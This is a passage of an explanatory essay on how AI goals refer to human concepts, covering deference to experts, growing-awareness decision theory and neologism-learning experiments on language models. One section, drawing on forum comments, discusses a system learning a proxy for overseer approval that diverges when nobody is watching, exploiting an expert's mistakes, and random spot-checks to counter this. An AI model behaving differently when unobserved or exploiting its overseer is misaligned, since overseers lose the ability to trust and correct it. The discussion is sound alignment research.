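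Feedback on a box is also useful if the same box comes back. If the owner reseals the opened boxes and returns them to the shelves, a robot that can read serial numbers can pick one that earlier feedback showed to contain a coin. It still can't tell which unopened boxes contain coins. Further training on the true reward can correct a zero-shot agent's estimates, but it also depends on the same cases coming back.

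### Deferring to someone who has the concept

People often talk about things they could not recognize. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted in 1975 that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He thought of both as deciduous trees, so nothing in his idea of an elm ruled out beeches. Yet when he said "elm", he was talking about elms, and he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm. He explained this by a "division of linguistic labour". Some people in a community can identify elms, and everyone else can use the word for the same trees because they intend to use it as the community does.

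A person can refer to elms without being able to find one. A gardener who, like Putnam, cannot tell elms from beeches will pick an elm from an equal mix of elm and beech saplings half the time. Like the robot with goal A, the gardener achieves 0 bits until an expert or a label shows which saplings are elms.

What a goal refers to determines what counts as success. A gardener who wants an elm and one who wants a sapling labeled "elm" will make the same choices as long as the labels are correct. If they learn that the nursery swapped the labels, only the first will change trees. Similarly, if designers want a system to defer to an expert, the system should treat the expert's verdict as evidence about the goal. If the verdict itself is the goal, the system has no reason to correct the expert's mistakes and may exploit them.

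Deference can also take many questions, and the number depends partly on the system's own concepts. If one tree in a thousand in a wood is an elm, a person who picks trees at random and asks an expert about each one needs about a thousand answers to find an elm. A person who can rule out everything except elms and beeches needs about two, if elms and beeches are equally common.

### When the overseer is absent

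A system might be able to predict an expert's verdicts without sharing any of the expert's concepts. In the comments under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth described an imaginary AI that models the whole world as quantum fields, the basic quantities of particle physics. The model includes people as patterns in these fields, so the AI can predict what they will say and do, but it doesn't reason with concepts such as "person" or "company". To give it a human goal, someone would have to specify the goal completely at the quantum level.

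The commenter ozziegooen did not see why this would be a problem, since such an AI could predict how people would answer a question like "Does this count as the company?" and so act as if it understood their concepts. Wentworth replied that the AI could hold a conversation without using human concepts, by simulating the effects of every sound its speaker could make and choosing the sound with the best result. But "best" would depend on the AI's own version of the goal, and its versions of "company" and "accept" might differ greatly from ours in unfamiliar situations. He added that he was playing devil's advocate, and that his central expectation was closer to ozziegooen's.

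Another commenter argued that the problem appears when no overseer is present. While a person is overseeing the AI, it can answer the question "Would a human accept this?" by predicting whether that person will make sounds of approval. Without an overseer, there is no such event to predict, so the AI's goal depends instead on quantities in its own model that happened to match the overseer's approval during training.

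The trainers can't point out the overseer to the AI because they don't know how to find a person in a model of the world made of quantum fields. They can only penalize the AI when its output differs from the overseer's, so it might learn to predict the sound waves in one part of a room, or the contents of one computer's memory. Either could match the overseer's opinions throughout training but be unrelated to them once the overseer has left.

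Another commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis, replied that the AI would have had a lot of practice at extracting human opinions from its model. To predict the next word of a philosopher's book, it would have to simulate the philosopher and extract the words from the simulation. Someone with a moral dilemma could use the same skill to find out what their favourite philosopher would say. Dukakis also suggested that someone could always be present, and that training on so much English text would favour concepts like those of English speakers. Developers could test the AI on data kept out of its training to look for a bad stand-in.

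The other commenter doubted that people could check every output of a deployed system. Held-out data usually come from the same sources as the training data, so an accidental match in one will usually appear in the other. A test cannot reproduce the overseer's absence, because someone has to judge the results.

In this story, a system that can simulate the overseer has the information it needs, so the overseer's opinion is not a missing referent. As a commenter called the gears to ascension pointed out, the system could in principle decode opinions from a simulated brain, and the question is how to demand that it do so. Dukakis gives good reasons to think that the necessary composition exists and that training exercises it. Training on many authors also removes the crudest stand-ins, because a rule about one room or one computer would fail on the next author.

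But in every training example, somebody gave an answer that left a record. A rule that predicts what the record will show and a rule that predicts what the person would say therefore give the same answers throughout training, however many authors the data includes. The rules differ when nobody is there to answer, which is when the system needs the rule about what the person would say. Which rule the system learns depends on both the training data and which rule is easier for the system to represent and find.

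The thought experiment is a worst case, and the commenter who raised the problem of absence conceded that a quantum-field model of the world would take an impossible amount of computation. For a system whose concepts resemble ours, the rule about the person may well be easier to learn. Even so, a system's agreement with an overseer who is present is weak evidence of what it will do without one. Developers can strengthen the evidence by letting the system finish a large batch of work, then randomly choosing which parts a person will judge. If the system can't predict the choice, it has to treat every part as one that someone may check. This doesn't help with work that nobody can judge.

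### Becoming aware of new possibilities

If nobody can be there to answer the system's questions, it needs to learn the concept. Doing so may change which possibilities the system considers, which raises the question of what happens to its existing goals. Standard decision theory assumes that an agent starts with a complete list of possibilities and only changes how likely it thinks they are. Theories of *growing awareness* cover what the agent should do when the list changes.

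In a *refinement*, an old possibility splits into several. In an *expansion*, the agent discovers a possibility that was not part of any old one. Suppose the owner of the boxes thinks each box contains a coin or is empty. Learning that some coins are gold and others copper is a refinement, while learning that some boxes contain a wasps' nest is an expansion.

In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for both cases, called "reverse Bayesianism". When an agent rules out a possibility by ordinary Bayesian updating, the relative probabilities of the others stay the same. Under reverse Bayesianism, the relative probabilities of the old possibilities also stay the same when the list grows. If "coin" and "empty" each had a probability of 0.5 and the owner gives "wasps" 0.1, the other two fall to 0.45 each. If "coin" instead splits into "gold" and "copper", their probabilities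 add up to 0.5. The rule doesn't determine how much probability a new possibility should receive.

The philosopher Richard Bradley defended a similar rule in 2017. Under this rule, agents should keep their old probabilities for the old possibilities, conditional on one of those possibilities being true.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, also philosophers, argued in 2021 that such rules don't always hold, because a new possibility may affect how well the old ones explain the evidence. In their example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after saying they had to work late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Someone then suggests a possibility you hadn't considered, that they might be planning a surprise party for you. You now have reason to lower the probability of an affair relative to that of an ordinary friendship, even though you had considered both from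 the start.

Refinement and expansion also affect preferences differently. Suppose the owner values a coin at 10 and an empty box at 0, then learns that one coin in five is gold and the rest copper. The old value of 10 might be an average of 50 for gold and 0 for copper, or both might be worth 10. The owner can still prefer a coin to an empty box on average, but the old preferences don't determine which coin is better. The diamond maximizer has the same problem when it learns about carbon-14.

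An expansion can reverse a choice between actions without changing the ranking of old outcomes. Before learning about the wasps, the owner valued opening a box at 0.5 × 10 = 5 and leaving it closed at 0. If a wasps' nest is worth −60, opening a box is worth 0.45 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = −1.5. A coin is still better than an empty box, but it is now better to leave the box closed. An expansion also leaves the system with no score for the new outcomes, so someone has to supply one, whereas after a refinement the system can at least apply the old score to every situation until someone improves it.

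These theories assume that the agent can still identify the old possibilities in the new list. When a system replaces its model altogether, it first has to work out how the old and new models correspond. De Blanc's mapping between models is an attempt to do this.

### Teaching a language model a new word

*Neologism learning* gives a language model a new word for a concept and leaves everything else in the model unchanged. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, proposed it because they believe that people and machines divide up the world differently, and that a shared vocabulary would help them to communicate. A language model represents each word in its vocabulary by a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. The method works in three steps:

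1. Add a new word with its own embedding.
2. Write prompts that use the word in ordinary sentences, and pair them with good and bad responses.
3. Adjust only the new embedding, so that the good responses become more likely.

If a prompt doesn't contain the new word, the model behaves exactly as before. But the method cannot give the model new information about the case at hand, such as what is inside a closed box.

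One of the first tests used a guessing game with the numbers 1 to 9. The language model Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of finding the right number in 100 guesses. Ten random guesses would find it 69% of the time. A new word trained to mean "different from earlier responses" made the model's guesses much more varied. The model could already produce the other numbers, and the word gave people a way to ask for them.

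In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method on seven simple concepts with Gemma-3-4B-IT. They measured how much each new word closed the gap between the model's usual responses and the training examples. They also asked the model what the words meant, had a stronger model summarize the replies, and used the summaries as instructions in place of the words.

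| Concept | Gap closed by the new word | Gap closed by the description |
|---|---|---|
| long answers | 36% | 39% |
| short answers | 105% | 110% |
| single sentences | 98% | 98% |
| frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% |
| flattery | 103% | 100% |
| refusals | 95% | 76% |
| wrong answers | 103% | 127% |
| average | 92% | 83% |

The descriptions were often effective, but some of the model's own synonyms made little sense to people. For the word that meant "single sentence", it generated "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request shortened the responses of a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash.

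The most difficult concept, "likely", depended on a second model. A response counted as likely if a stronger Gemini model gave it a higher probability than it gave a reference response. The new word produced such responses 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts with five examples. Hewitt and colleagues trained this word together with words for "short" and "numerical", and suggest that the model learned part of its meaning from responses that were both short and likely.

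Brevity may account for much of the result. When asked for a likely answer, the model gave a short one 63% of the time, and the word for "short" on its own produced likely answers 72% of the time. When the researchers asked for answers that were both likely and numerical, only 4% were short, and the share of likely answers fell to 24%. That was still more than twice the 11% from prompts with examples, so the word for "likely" probably conveyed something besides brevity. But the overall pattern is what we would expect if the model relied heavily on brevity as a proxy.

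Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) compared new words with low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. The new words worked better when both methods used the same data and training settings, though other settings might suit fine-tuning better.

#### Learning from definitions

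In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) tried to teach a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model a new token from definitions, as people often learn words. They used 20 paragraphs defining hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce, and replaced the word "hallucinations" with the new token. They trained only the token's embedding, by having the model predict the text of the definitions. Then they gave the model 1,000 factual questions with different instructions.

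| Instruction | Correct | Hallucinated | No answer | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 25.1% | 28.7% | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| do not generate [new token] | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% | 44.6% |
| generate [new token] | 16.5% | 31.2% | 52.3% | 34.6% |
| do not generate hallucinations | 15.5% | 19.1% | 65.4% | 44.8% |

The new token affected the model in the expected direction. But telling the model to avoid hallucinations, with either the token or the ordinary word, mainly made it answer fewer questions. It lost correct answers along with false ones, so the answers it gave were no more reliable. Sastre and Rosá suggest that the model is poor at predicting which of its answers will be wrong. It can use a word for hallucinations without being able to identify them, much as Putnam could with elms. To improve, it would need better information about its own errors or an outside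 check, rather than a better definition.

#### Using a new word as well as understanding it

In Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, the models could read the new words but not produce them. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) tested whether a small image-and-text model could also produce new words, with "wug" as the singular and "wugs" as the plural. In most of the examples shown, the model completed sentences with the right form for the number mentioned, but in one it ended the sentence instead of producing the plural.

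*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) introduces a new word for an unwanted trait and trains the word's input and output representations together, so that the model can both read and write it. During later fine-tuning, the word serves as the whole system prompt, the standing instruction given to a model. The developers remove the word before deployment, hoping that the model has tied the trait to the word instead of adopting the trait generally.

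#### Learning a concept from the prompt

A model can learn a new concept from its prompt, without training, but may not be able to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned common words to the squares of a grid or to points on a line. They showed four open-weight models a long sequence of these words, generated by a random walk between neighbouring positions. The prompt did not describe the layout, but the models' activations gradually came to reflect it, with words at neighbouring positions represented more similarly.

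The models could usually continue the walk immediately after it. They did much worse if an instruction to answer came between the walk and their reply, although their activations reflected the grid about equally well either way. In a harder task, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as "move two squares down", and the models had to apply it to a new word. On a grid of 16 words, they were right about 40% of the time. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so using the grid they had inferred was much of the difficulty. More advanced models that write out their reasoning did better, but were still unreliable.

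Written explanations are not always enough either. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn new knowledge from a supplied text and apply it, using 1,899 tasks based on 500 texts. The best model tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, though newer models may do better.

A familiar word can also bring unwanted associations. *KoAGE* (2026) asked models how people had formed new Korean words. When a word looked familiar, models often kept their existing analysis of it even when the prompt included the correct definition. The study tested word formation rather than goal pursuit, but it suggests that developers teaching a system a new concept should choose a word that doesn't already have a meaning for the system.
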